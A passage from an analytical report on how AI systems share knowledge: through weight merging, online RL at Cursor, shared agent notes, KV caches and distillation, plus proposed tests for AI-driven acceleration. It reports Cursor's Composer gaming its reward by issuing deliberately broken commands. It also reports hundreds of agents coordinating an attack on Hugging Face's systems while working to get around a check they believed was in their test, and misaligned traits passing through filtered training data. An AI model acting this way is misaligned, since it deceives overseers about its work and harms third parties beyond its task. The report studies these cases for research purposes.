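The alternative to merging is to gather all the data in one place and train a single model on it. With merging, the people who train the specialist models do not have to share their data, but it saves computing only if those models already exist. Wang and colleagues found that merged models performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the subjects together, with negligible extra computing.

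Yadav and colleagues also tested their models on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had been trained on. On these tasks, merging more than six specialists based on the larger instruction-following models produced a model that outperformed one trained on all eight of the original tasks together. This may be because averaging removes quirks that each specialist picked up from its own data.

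Merged models usually performed worse than the specialists on the tasks the specialists had practised. Joint training can also produce a level of skill that no specialist has. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) compared five specialists with Tulu 3, a model of the same kind trained on many tasks together. Most of the specialists matched or beat Tulu 3 in their own fields, but it was considerably better at programming than the programming specialist. The researchers identified interference between the specialists' weight changes as the main obstacle to merging the models.

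Merging is therefore a useful, low-compute approximation to joint training, especially for large models whose specialists have related skills. There is less evidence that copies could learn thousands of unrelated things and then combine them all. The experiments mostly merged fewer than ten specialists, and they tested broad skills, such as algebra or summarising, far more often than individual new facts.

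### From users' experience to new weights

Companies usually release new weights every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, says it updates its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these reactions into training. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

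0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. That time covers several stages:

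- **Collecting.** Users respond to an edit within about an hour, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions.
- **Scoring.** Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
- **Training.** The system computes how all the weights should change.
- **Testing.** The new version runs through a set of tests, to make sure that it has not become noticeably worse at anything.
- **Release.** If the results are good, the company loads the new weights onto its machines.

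Sending the weights is a small part of the cycle. Using less data would not make the cycle much shorter, because users' reactions are noisy and the system needs large batches to make progress. In tests with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and no outsider has confirmed them.

A fast cycle can spread bad behavior as quickly as improvements. Cursor at first excluded from training any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a penalty. It also began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A longer testing period would have exposed fewer users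 to such faults but delayed useful improvements.

Fleets of robots and cars follow the same pattern. The machines record their experience, a central computer trains on it, and every machine receives the new weights. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described an experiment in which between six and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects. The team trained one network for all of the arms on the combined data, even though the arms and their cameras differed slightly. Collecting the data took two months. Robot arms can practise only as fast as they can move, and carmakers have to test new driving software far more carefully than companies have to test tools that suggest code.

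These systems are the closest match for Hinton's image of ten thousand people who all know whatever one of them has learned. But the individual copies do not learn anything while they work. They produce records, which the company uses in one central training run before copying the new weights to every machine. Those weights reflect patterns across a huge number of interactions, so a single user's remark about a renamed function would have almost no effect on them. Hinton's mechanism explains well how a model learns during training, but it does not accurately describe how quickly copies of a chatbot in use share information, or what they share.

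A company could try to close this gap by having each copy compute gradients from its own conversations and average them with the others' every 20 minutes, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. The network connections would not prevent this, but a copy needs several times as much memory to train as to answer questions, and most conversations do not contain a reliable right answer to learn from. The company would also have only 20 minutes to check whether the new weights were safe to release.

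## What can AI systems teach one another through text, shared memory and training data?

AI agents can give one another facts and instructions within seconds. In several experiments, notes that agents had written raised other agents' success rates on new tasks by about two to 17 percentage points. But a badly chosen note can make an agent fail at a task it could otherwise do. Skills that nobody can put into words take hours or weeks to pass on, because another model has to train on examples of them.

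None of these methods averages the weights or gradients of different copies. They differ mainly in what they transfer and how long it lasts:

| What one system passes on | Time until another can use it | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|
| A message or note | Seconds | Nothing, unless the scaffold saves the text |
| A skill file or a program | Seconds, plus any testing | The file, which any agent can open later |
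| A shared pool of memories | Seconds to search it | The pool, including its mistakes |
| The model's internal state while reading | Under a second to about half a minute | Usually nothing; a saved copy works only with the same weights |
| Training examples (distillation) | Hours to weeks | A lasting change in the other model's weights |

### Notes, skill files and programs

A note in a shared file can give every instance a single fact, such as a function's new name. A skill file can give them a whole procedure. It is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, often with scripts and templates that the agent can use. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, whose instructions have a median length of about 1,200 tokens. A context of a million tokens could hold about 800 of that length, with no room left for the task. Agents therefore usually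 see short descriptions and open only the files that look relevant, so an agent can easily miss a warning it doesn't know it needs.

Some skills are hard to pass on in writing. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. After 50,000 examples, the model's average error was 1.05. A copy without this training, given 128 worked examples in its prompt, had an average error of 5.59, slightly worse than giving the average answer every time (5.46).

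Training similarly raised accuracy at counting letters in a list of unusual words from 27.3% to 97.6%, while the best written instructions raised it only to 29.8%. But a short program can count letters perfectly, and one agent can send it to all the others. Agents can share a skill as code whenever somebody can state the procedure exactly. A model that has learned to imitate a random network from examples has no such procedure to share.

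### Do shared notes help with new tasks?

Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had written or selected. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know most of the usual procedures.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a task chosen at random, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference. The files were also written by people, and when three of the agents had to write their own before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. Writing the files took effort away from the task, some files presented errors as fact, and the agents never found some of the others.

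Agents do better when their notes come from experience. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt tasks from six programming benchmarks and turned the attempts into memories. An agent working on one benchmark could use only memories from the other five. For each task, the system picked the three memories closest in meaning to the agent's plan.

The format of the memories affected the result. These are the average success rates for agents running on GPT-5-mini, with up to three attempts at each task:

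| Memories in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Full record of commands and results | 53.4% |
| Reusable series of commands | 53.8% |
| Summary of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| General lesson without task details | 56.0% |

The lessons that transferred were mostly general working practices, such as checking a result before submitting it. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points from general lessons. These gains are small, but the agents were using experience from quite different kinds of programming.

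Notes help more when the new tasks resemble the old ones. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a system studied failures on 16 tasks and wrote skills that raised success on 86 unseen tasks by nine to 17 points. The skills helped only where agents were still making the same kinds of mistake.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a system closer to the popular picture of AI knowledge sharing. Agents serving different users pool their general experience but keep each user's preferences separate. The system outperformed separate memories on web browsing, personalised assistance and programming with all four models tested. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own.

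Experience from different models can also be complementary. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills based on several models' attempts, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills based on one model's attempts. This is some of the better evidence for pooling, because the combined skills beat even the best single-model set.

### When a note does harm

Giving agents more text can help them less. In *SkillsBench*, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skill files, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Compact instructions raised scores by 19.0 points and exhaustive ones by 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files than without them, sometimes because a file prescribed a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

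A search by similarity can also retrieve instructions for the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a simulated science task that an agent without memory solved. An agent with a memory system found a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it word for word and scored −100. Linking opposing procedures, so that the system also retrieved a warning, largely fixed the problem across the benchmark.

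Notes also go out of date. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) analyses a game in which one control reverses direction between levels. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. The note was correct when the agent wrote it, so checking it then could not have caught the problem.

In a shared memory, such errors reach every reader. A majority vote among 1,000 instances may still give the right answer if their mistakes are independent, but it probably won't if they all rely on the same wrong note. Because sharing spreads errors as well as useful discoveries, it is important to test notes before releasing them, which takes much longer than copying a file.

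### 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages

Agents exchanged text on a far larger scale during the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined a single attack on Hugging Face's systems.

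Some of this was learning, in that agents could use what others had found. Early on 11 July, one agent made a discovery, and another reproduced it and posted the result. By the afternoon, nearly all the agents active in the exchange had joined the follow-up work. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group had done things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks but gave the others useful information.

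Much of the rest was coordination. Agents asked for help, assigned work and agreed on rules for using shared tools. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and it complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents also shared a false belief that their test included a certain check. They put a great deal of work into getting around it, and still held the belief after tens of thousands of messages.

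The incident shows that text can spread a discovery through hundreds of agents within hours. It gives little evidence about whether the agents became more capable, because nobody tested them on new tasks with and without the messages. The group also had far more computing power than any single agent. The agents' weights did not change, so a new instance without access to the messages would start without the group's findings.

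### Groups against one agent with the same budget

If exchanging messages helps in itself, a group of agents should outperform a single agent that does the same total amount of thinking. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several linked facts. They gave each system the same number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes while working out an answer. The groups divided these tokens among agents that solved successive steps, took different roles, debated one another or answered separately.

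The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for the debating agents and 37.6% for those that solved successive steps. With 100 tokens, most groups did better than the single agent, but the models barely reasoned with so few tokens.

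Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message based only on C cannot reveal more about the answer than C does, and it may leave something out. In practice, models overlook details in long or confusing texts, so Tran and Kiela predict that groups will catch up when a single agent can't use its context well.

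The theorem does not apply when agents have seen different things. If one agent has read a contract and another has read the emails about it, a message from one can give the other information it lacks. Tran and Kiela's agents all started from the same question and, within each group, ran on the same model, so they had no separate experience to pool. Their result is good evidence that dividing up a chain of reasoning adds no knowledge, but it provides little evidence about shared memories. A fair test of shared memories would also have to count the resources used in the attempts that produced them.

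Comparing agents on equal computing budgets also ignores how long they take. Ten agents working in parallel may finish much sooner than one, even if they need more computing power in total.

### Passing internal states instead of words

Agents can also share their conclusions without putting them into words. When a model reads a text, each of its layers calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The keys help the model find earlier tokens that are relevant to the one it is processing, and the values contain what it takes from them. The model stores both in a KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

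Two agents that run on the same model can pass this cache directly. The system in *Agent Primitives* (2026) does this without training. It joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's instructions and renumbers the positions, so the receiver can continue as if it had processed everything itself.

If the sender has only read a document, handing over its cache saves time but adds no knowledge, because the receiver could calculate the same contents by reading the document itself. The cache can add something if the sender has also reasoned without words. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents do this by feeding their internal states back into the model, then hand over the resulting cache. The paper reports that they were more accurate, used fewer tokens and answered faster than groups that exchanged text.

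Caches are much larger than the text they represent. In a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, the cache for a 10,000-token document is 3.3 gigabytes, while the text is about 40 kilobytes. Sending that cache takes less than a tenth of a second over a 400-gigabit link, but 26 seconds over a one-gigabit link. *KVMARK* (2026) describes work that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a method that sends the cache of only one layer.

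Different models represent the same text with different numbers, so they need a translator. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained one for pairs of models. Both models read the question, and the translator adds information from the sender's cache to the receiver's:

new cache<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>n</sub> + F<sub>n</sub>(C<sub>n</sub>, S<sub>m</sub>).

Here C<sub>n</sub> is the receiver's cache at layer n, S<sub>m</sub> is the sender's cache at the matching layer m, and F<sub>n</sub> is the translator for layer n. A learned switch can turn the addition off at layers where it doesn't help. For the main results, Fu and colleagues trained the translator on 500,000 examples without changing the weights of either model.

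With the translated cache, average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than with the individual models alone, and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the sender wrote an analysis for the receiver. The cache was also 2.5 times as fast as text on average. For one pair of very small models, an answer took 0.45 seconds with the cache and 1.6 seconds with text, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens one after another.

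These tests used multiple-choice questions, which need only short answers, and models with at most 14 billion weights. Connecting ten models would also mean training 90 translators if every pair needs one in each direction. People can't check a cache for mistakes by reading it, as they can with a note. Most importantly, a cache passes on how a model has processed a particular text, so the receiver does not keep a new skill for its next task.

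### Teaching through training data

Distillation can pass on a skill permanently, because it changes the student's weights. It usually works like this:

1. Engineers collect prompts that cover what the student should learn.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. A filter removes answers that are wrong or badly formatted.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights to make it answer more like the teacher.
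5. Engineers test the student on new tasks and check whether it has lost any older skills.

The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. If the teacher gives Canberra a 90% chance of being the next word and Sydney 8%, the written answer contains only "Canberra", while the probabilities also show that Sydney is the most likely mistake. The probabilities provide more information per example, but engineers need access to the teacher's internals to use them. Written answers are enough to teach a student with a completely different design.

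Teaching even a narrow skill can take a lot of data. Dubiński and colleagues used 39,600 examples to teach a model to count letters reliably, and 50,000 for the random network. Their examples used known answers instead of a teacher model's, but a teacher that had mastered these skills would have to supply a similar number of examples.

A teacher model can write the training data quickly if many instances run in parallel. For 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each, one instance producing 100 tokens per second needs nearly six days, but 1,000 instances need less than ten minutes. Training the student takes longer because its steps must run in sequence, and engineers often repeat the process after finding problems in the data or the tests. Distillation is therefore fast compared with human education, but far too slow to count as instant sharing.

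### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

A student model can also learn things that its training data do not appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation from its output and trained a student on the result. The student started as a copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about owls. Training raised the share of answers in which it named owls as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

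The same method also passed on broadly harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher. Putting the number sequences into a model's context did not transfer the traits, so the student had to train on them. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a model from the Qwen family. This suggests the numbers contain no message about owls that any model could read. A simple example shows how a trait could pass without one. Suppose a model's response to number prompts depends on the sum of two weights, a + b, and its liking for owls depends on a alone. Both weights start at zero, and the teacher's instruction in effect raises a to 1. The student trains to match the teacher's sum of 1, and gradient descent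 raises both weights equally, to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although it trained only on numbers. In a model with a different history, the response to numbers might depend on other weights, so the same training would leave its liking for owls unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for very small changes. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by Δ. Let J describe how the outputs on some set of prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, and one small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJ<sup>T</sup>JΔ, where η is a positive step size. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results gives

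Δ · ηJ<sup>T</sup>JΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher was trained for a particular goal, the student's step also cannot make the student worse at that goal, to a first approximation. But the result doesn't show how far the student moves, which could be almost nothing. Real training also takes thousands of steps.

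### How robust is subliminal learning?

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for animal preferences in a Qwen model, though the size of the effect differed for some animals. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the details of training. When they varied the number of extra weights that LoRA trains, the effect was strongest at intermediate numbers. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

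The effect also depended on the prompt. With Qwen's standard instructions during both training and testing, a student model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the test omitted those instructions, the figure never exceeded 13.1%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They tested small public models, though, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

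Animal preferences are also very simple traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes their transfer to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model towards a certain behaviour when added to its internal state. On this account, the student learns to add the same vector to its own internal state. Traits did not transfer if such a vector could not produce them in the teacher, and the vectors affected predictions most reliably on text written by the model they came from.

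Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex skills can pass between models in the same way. They had the letter-counting model answer 11,000 ordinary requests, removed anything related to letters or spelling, and trained a fresh copy on the answers. In the best setup, the copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student model from another family did not improve, although it could learn to count letters from direct examples.

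The random network was harder to pass on. A student trained on a teacher's unrelated text reproduced 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear fit. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. When it trained on the text alone, it learned to give answers in the right format but not the right numbers.

These experiments show that a new skill can partly transfer through unrelated text. They do not address the objection by Nief and colleagues, because every student model used LoRA.

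Models may not always need a shared origin to pass on traits, either. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary sentences instead of numbers.

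Subliminal learning is a poor way to share knowledge deliberately. It works best between models that started from the same weights, and a company with two such models could copy the teacher in minutes without losing anything. The effect matters more as a risk in distillation, where a student may acquire an unwanted trait even if a filter removes all mention of it from the training data, especially if the two models are closely related.

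## Which observations would settle the question?

The most decisive test of agents that rewrite their own scaffolds would cost only about $9,000. Testing for compounding would take years, because outsiders would need to see about seven to ten successive models to tell whether a company's pace was still rising. Companies already hold most of the data on AI-built successors, but they decide who may see it. Designs below without a named source are this report's proposals, not established protocols.

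### A late improver against an early one

The October 2026 audit of self-improving agents found only four papers that ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget. A stronger version of that comparison would have four steps:

1. Let an agent rewrite itself for 50 generations, and save copies of its improver after generations 5 and 50.
2. Give both improvers the same fresh agent, which neither has worked on, with the same model and the same spending limit.
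3. Let each improver work on its agent for ten rounds without changing itself.
4. After every round, score the agents on tasks that nobody had published when the model was trained.

The researchers would have to repeat all four steps from the beginning many times. If they only reran step 3 with one late improver, they would learn whether that improver was good, but not whether self-rewriting usually produces good ones.

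A standard rule gives the number of repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

runs per side ≈ 16 × (spread between runs / difference to detect)².

A comparison needs 64 runs per side to detect a difference half as large as the usual spread between runs. With three runs per side, as in Weco's "ignition test", researchers can reliably detect only differences more than twice the spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine rerun cost about $45 a run. At that price, 64 runs to produce the improvers and 128 to compare them would cost about $8,600, not including the held-out tests.

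A tie between early and late improvers would count against believers. It would mean that the loop was not getting better at improving agents, even if the agents themselves kept improving. Sceptics would be wrong if the late improver gained more and its lead kept growing, so that generation 100 beat generation 50 just as generation 50 had beaten generation 5. A lead that appeared once and then stayed the same would suggest a single useful fix.

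### Teaching a released model a new field

Researchers can already put new knowledge into a model's weights. The dispute is whether a model in use can do this by itself, quickly and without damaging its existing knowledge. To test this, researchers could invent a programming language, so that no training data could contain it, and give it to three copies of one model. The first copy would be allowed to update its weights, the second could only keep notes, and the third would start every task afresh. All three would get the same tasks and the same amount of computing.

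The researchers would measure how much each copy improves per hour, how much of that improvement remains weeks later, and how much its older skills decline. Because later training causes forgetting, the retention test will be too easy unless the first copy learns other new fields during those weeks.

Suppose the first copy goes from solving 10% of the tasks to solving 60% in 20 hours. A month later it still solves 50%, and its score on older tests has fallen from 80% to 78%. It gained 2.5 points an hour, kept four-fifths of the gain and lost little elsewhere. But if the copy with notes reached 60% in two hours, the experiment would give a company no reason to prefer updating the weights.

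If notes worked better, or if the first copy learned only when people supplied the right answers, believers would have to explain why. A compiler checks much of the work in a programming language, so the researchers should repeat the test in a field without one, such as the customs of an invented office where a manager comments only occasionally. Sceptics would be wrong if the first copy beat the notes in both fields and kept most of what it had learned.

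A stronger claim is that the model also gets better at learning. If that is true, it should learn its fourth field faster than its first. Different copies would need to learn the fields in different orders, in case the fourth field was easier.

### Research teams with and without the newest model

The evidence that AI speeds up the building of its successors has no control group. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the organisation's randomised trial of programmers as a promising method for early warning of automated AI research. The later trial was weakened because many programmers would no longer work without AI.

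A company could avoid most of this problem by withholding only its newest model from a random half of its research teams for three months. Those teams would keep the previous model while the others used the new one. Every team would have the same compute and try to make training more efficient. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which model each team had used.

The number of teams limits what such a trial can detect. If a team's output typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, then by the rule above the trial needs nine teams per side to detect a doubling of output, but about 120 to detect a 20% gain. A large company could confirm or rule out a dramatic effect within a few months, but probably not a modest one.

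If teams with the new model ran more experiments but got no better results, believers would have to give up the idea that busier researchers mean faster progress. If real improvements at fixed compute doubled, sceptics would find the result very hard to explain away. The comparison would still miss everything older models contribute, so a third group with a year-old model would be useful. Teams would have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, because shared discoveries would help the control group and hide part of the effect.

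The company should also track work that software can't grade. METR found in a research note that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Every quarter, specialists could grade a random sample of AI research work, mixed with samples from earlier quarters to check that their standards had not changed. If the share they accepted rose much more slowly than test scores, the scores would be overstating progress.

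Automatically scored tests also need constant replacement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Could Anthropic's 14-day wait serve as an experiment?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for research on future models during the first 14 days after training it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he meant the wait as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The wait could also serve as a natural experiment, in which a rule separates two groups or periods much as a researcher would. If the newest model speeds up research, the pace should rise after day 14. A fixed rule also prevents managers from choosing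 the date because a project is going well.

Two weeks is a short time to measure a new model's effect on research. Researchers keep the previous model during the wait, so the comparison covers only what the new model adds. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about 2.8 days of work by waiting. That is too little to show up in the score of the next model, which takes months to develop.

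Anthropic could instead count improvements to its training methods that pass internal tests. Suppose its researchers make 20 of these during the wait and would make 24 in the next two weeks. Random variation would typically change the difference between two such counts by six or seven, so Anthropic could not detect this 20% gain from one model. It would need about 22 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, though a doubling from 20 to 40 would be clear after two models. Judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent unreleased models came about five or six weeks apart. At that rate, 22 models would take more than two years.

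Staff could also save suitable work for day 15, which would make the new model look more useful than it is. Other changes may coincide with the wait. CNA reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and pushed back the full internal release of a frontier model.

The company could make the wait a much better experiment by varying its length. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would get the model on day 15 and the others on day 43. The company would compare the two groups over the four weeks in between, so a busy season or a change in policy would affect both equally. The longer wait would slow some teams further, which fits its purpose of slowing research down.

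### How many models would reveal compounding?

A single good model cannot show whether a company's progress has permanently sped up. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to deliver more than half a year of progress in two months, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each used to gain 2.5 points on a capability index. It then releases one far above the trend. If this was a single jump, later models will again gain 2.5 points each. If the pace has doubled, they will gain 5. Each model's measured score differs from the true trend by about 2 points, because benchmarks are imperfect and some models turn out better than others.

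With n evenly spaced models and a typical error of σ points, the uncertainty in the gain per model is

σ × √(12 / [n(n² − 1)]).

With two models, the standard error of the slope is 2.8 points, which is more than the difference between the two candidate slopes, 2.5 and 5. With four models it falls to 0.9, which gives about an 80% chance of telling the two cases apart. The model that made the jump is the first of the four, so three more are needed, which will take another nine months.

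Compounding is harder to recognise, because the gains themselves have to keep growing. If each model gains d points more than the one before, the uncertainty in d is

2σ × √(180 / [n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)]).

The table gives the number of models needed for about an 80% chance of detecting each pattern:

| What the company wants to tell apart | Error of 1 point | Error of 2 points | Error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
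| A doubled pace from a single jump | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gains of 5, 6.25, 7.5 and so on from a steady 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Gains of 5, 5.5, 6 and so on from a steady 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

With an error of 2 points, ten models would span more than two years. Very fast compounding would be obvious sooner, but still too late to serve as a warning.

Releasing models more often would not help much. With one every six weeks, each gains half as much, so it takes seven to tell a doubling from a jump, and those seven also span nine months. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old pace and the date of the change are known and that errors are independent, whereas successive models often share the same strengths and gaps. More models also cannot remove an error that affects all of them in the same way. Brinsa reports, for example, that METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on the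 distribution of task difficulty it assumed, and that most of the alternatives fitted about equally well.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy measures acceleration by comparing the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. This baseline is better than an average of earlier years, because an unusually slow year would lower the average and make the acceleration look larger.

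The company would also have to record how many researchers it had and how many chips it used for training, experiments and running agents. If the pace kept rising over seven to ten models while these inputs grew no faster than before, sceptics would be wrong about compounding, at least over that period. If the pace levelled off while AI did a growing share of the work, the loop would be too weak to sustain acceleration. If the pace rose and the inputs also grew faster than before, no one could tell from the record alone which had caused the other, and only a randomised trial would help.

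### Testing whether copies can pool what they learn

Published merging experiments mostly combine fewer than ten specialists, which usually share many skills. Testing the popular claim requires many copies that have learned different things. Researchers could invent 256 subjects, each with its own facts and a skill to practise, and train one copy on each. They would then combine 2, 8, 32 and all 256 copies, and compare each result with a single model trained on the same subjects. Both approaches would use the same number of chips.

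The score should exclude what the model could do beforehand:

share retained = (combined model − original model) / (jointly trained model − original model).

If the original model scores 20%, the jointly trained one 90% and the combined one 55%, the combined model has half the gain that joint training produces. Some questions should require facts from two subjects, because a group that has pooled its knowledge should be able to connect what different copies learned.

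The researchers should report the total time, including training, combining and testing, and compare one merge at the end with averaging every 20 minutes. The case for instant knowledge sharing requires that the share of each copy's knowledge retained after merging stays near one as the number of copies grows, and that the whole process takes less time than joint training. If the share falls steadily as copies are added, copies can pool common skills but not an unlimited amount of separate knowledge. The test should include the best merging methods available, because plain averaging dilutes separate changes and will probably do badly.

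A much simpler test would check whether chatbots in use share what they learn. Testers would tell one of 1,000 running instances that a function has a new name, then ask the other 999 for that name after a minute, an hour and a week. They would do this once with a shared memory file and once without any saved text. If the other instances gave the new name only when they had the file, the instances would have shared text rather than changes to their weights.

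### Measures that companies could publish

In late November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time in pretraining. It proposed these figures as a measure of pace and called on other companies to publish theirs, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four tokens.

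A computer can calculate perplexity on any text, so nobody has to write new tests as models improve. But perplexity doesn't capture the gains from later training, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. It also falls when a company only uses more compute. Perplexity at a fixed amount of compute would be more useful here, provided that companies used the same text, kept it out of their training data and adjusted for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

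The amount of code a company produces is easier to publish but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of individual researchers. If research output is proportional to code<sup>1/3</sup> × other work<sup>2/3</sup>, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work doubles the output, because 8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2.

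The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Reviewers could check the main assumption by judging how much of a random sample of merged code anyone would have written without AI.

METR has tried two other approaches that outsiders could repeat. It classified human and agent contributions to NanoGPT, the public contest to train a small language model faster. Anyone can inspect the contest records, but they cover one narrow problem. METR also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on how much agents raised their productivity. A company could apply that method to its researchers without publishing any transcripts.

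Revenue is visible to outsiders and does not depend on benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. However, OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $10 million and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up. Any industry-wide index can mislead in the same way, so each company should publish its own index.

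### Checking private data without publishing it

METR saw data at Anthropic that outsiders lack. Besides benchmark scores and compute figures, the data included efficiency gains, spending on agents and records of which staff had contributed to progress, according to the list thezvi quotes. Brinsa says that among the most useful facts were the dates when most employees could first use each model, because they put unreleased and public models on one timeline. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not run its own tests on them.

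Evaluators could check much more without revealing how a company works:

- **Agree on the calculation first.** The company and the evaluators would publish the formula, the baseline and the models to include before anyone calculated the result, so neither could choose a convenient analysis afterwards.
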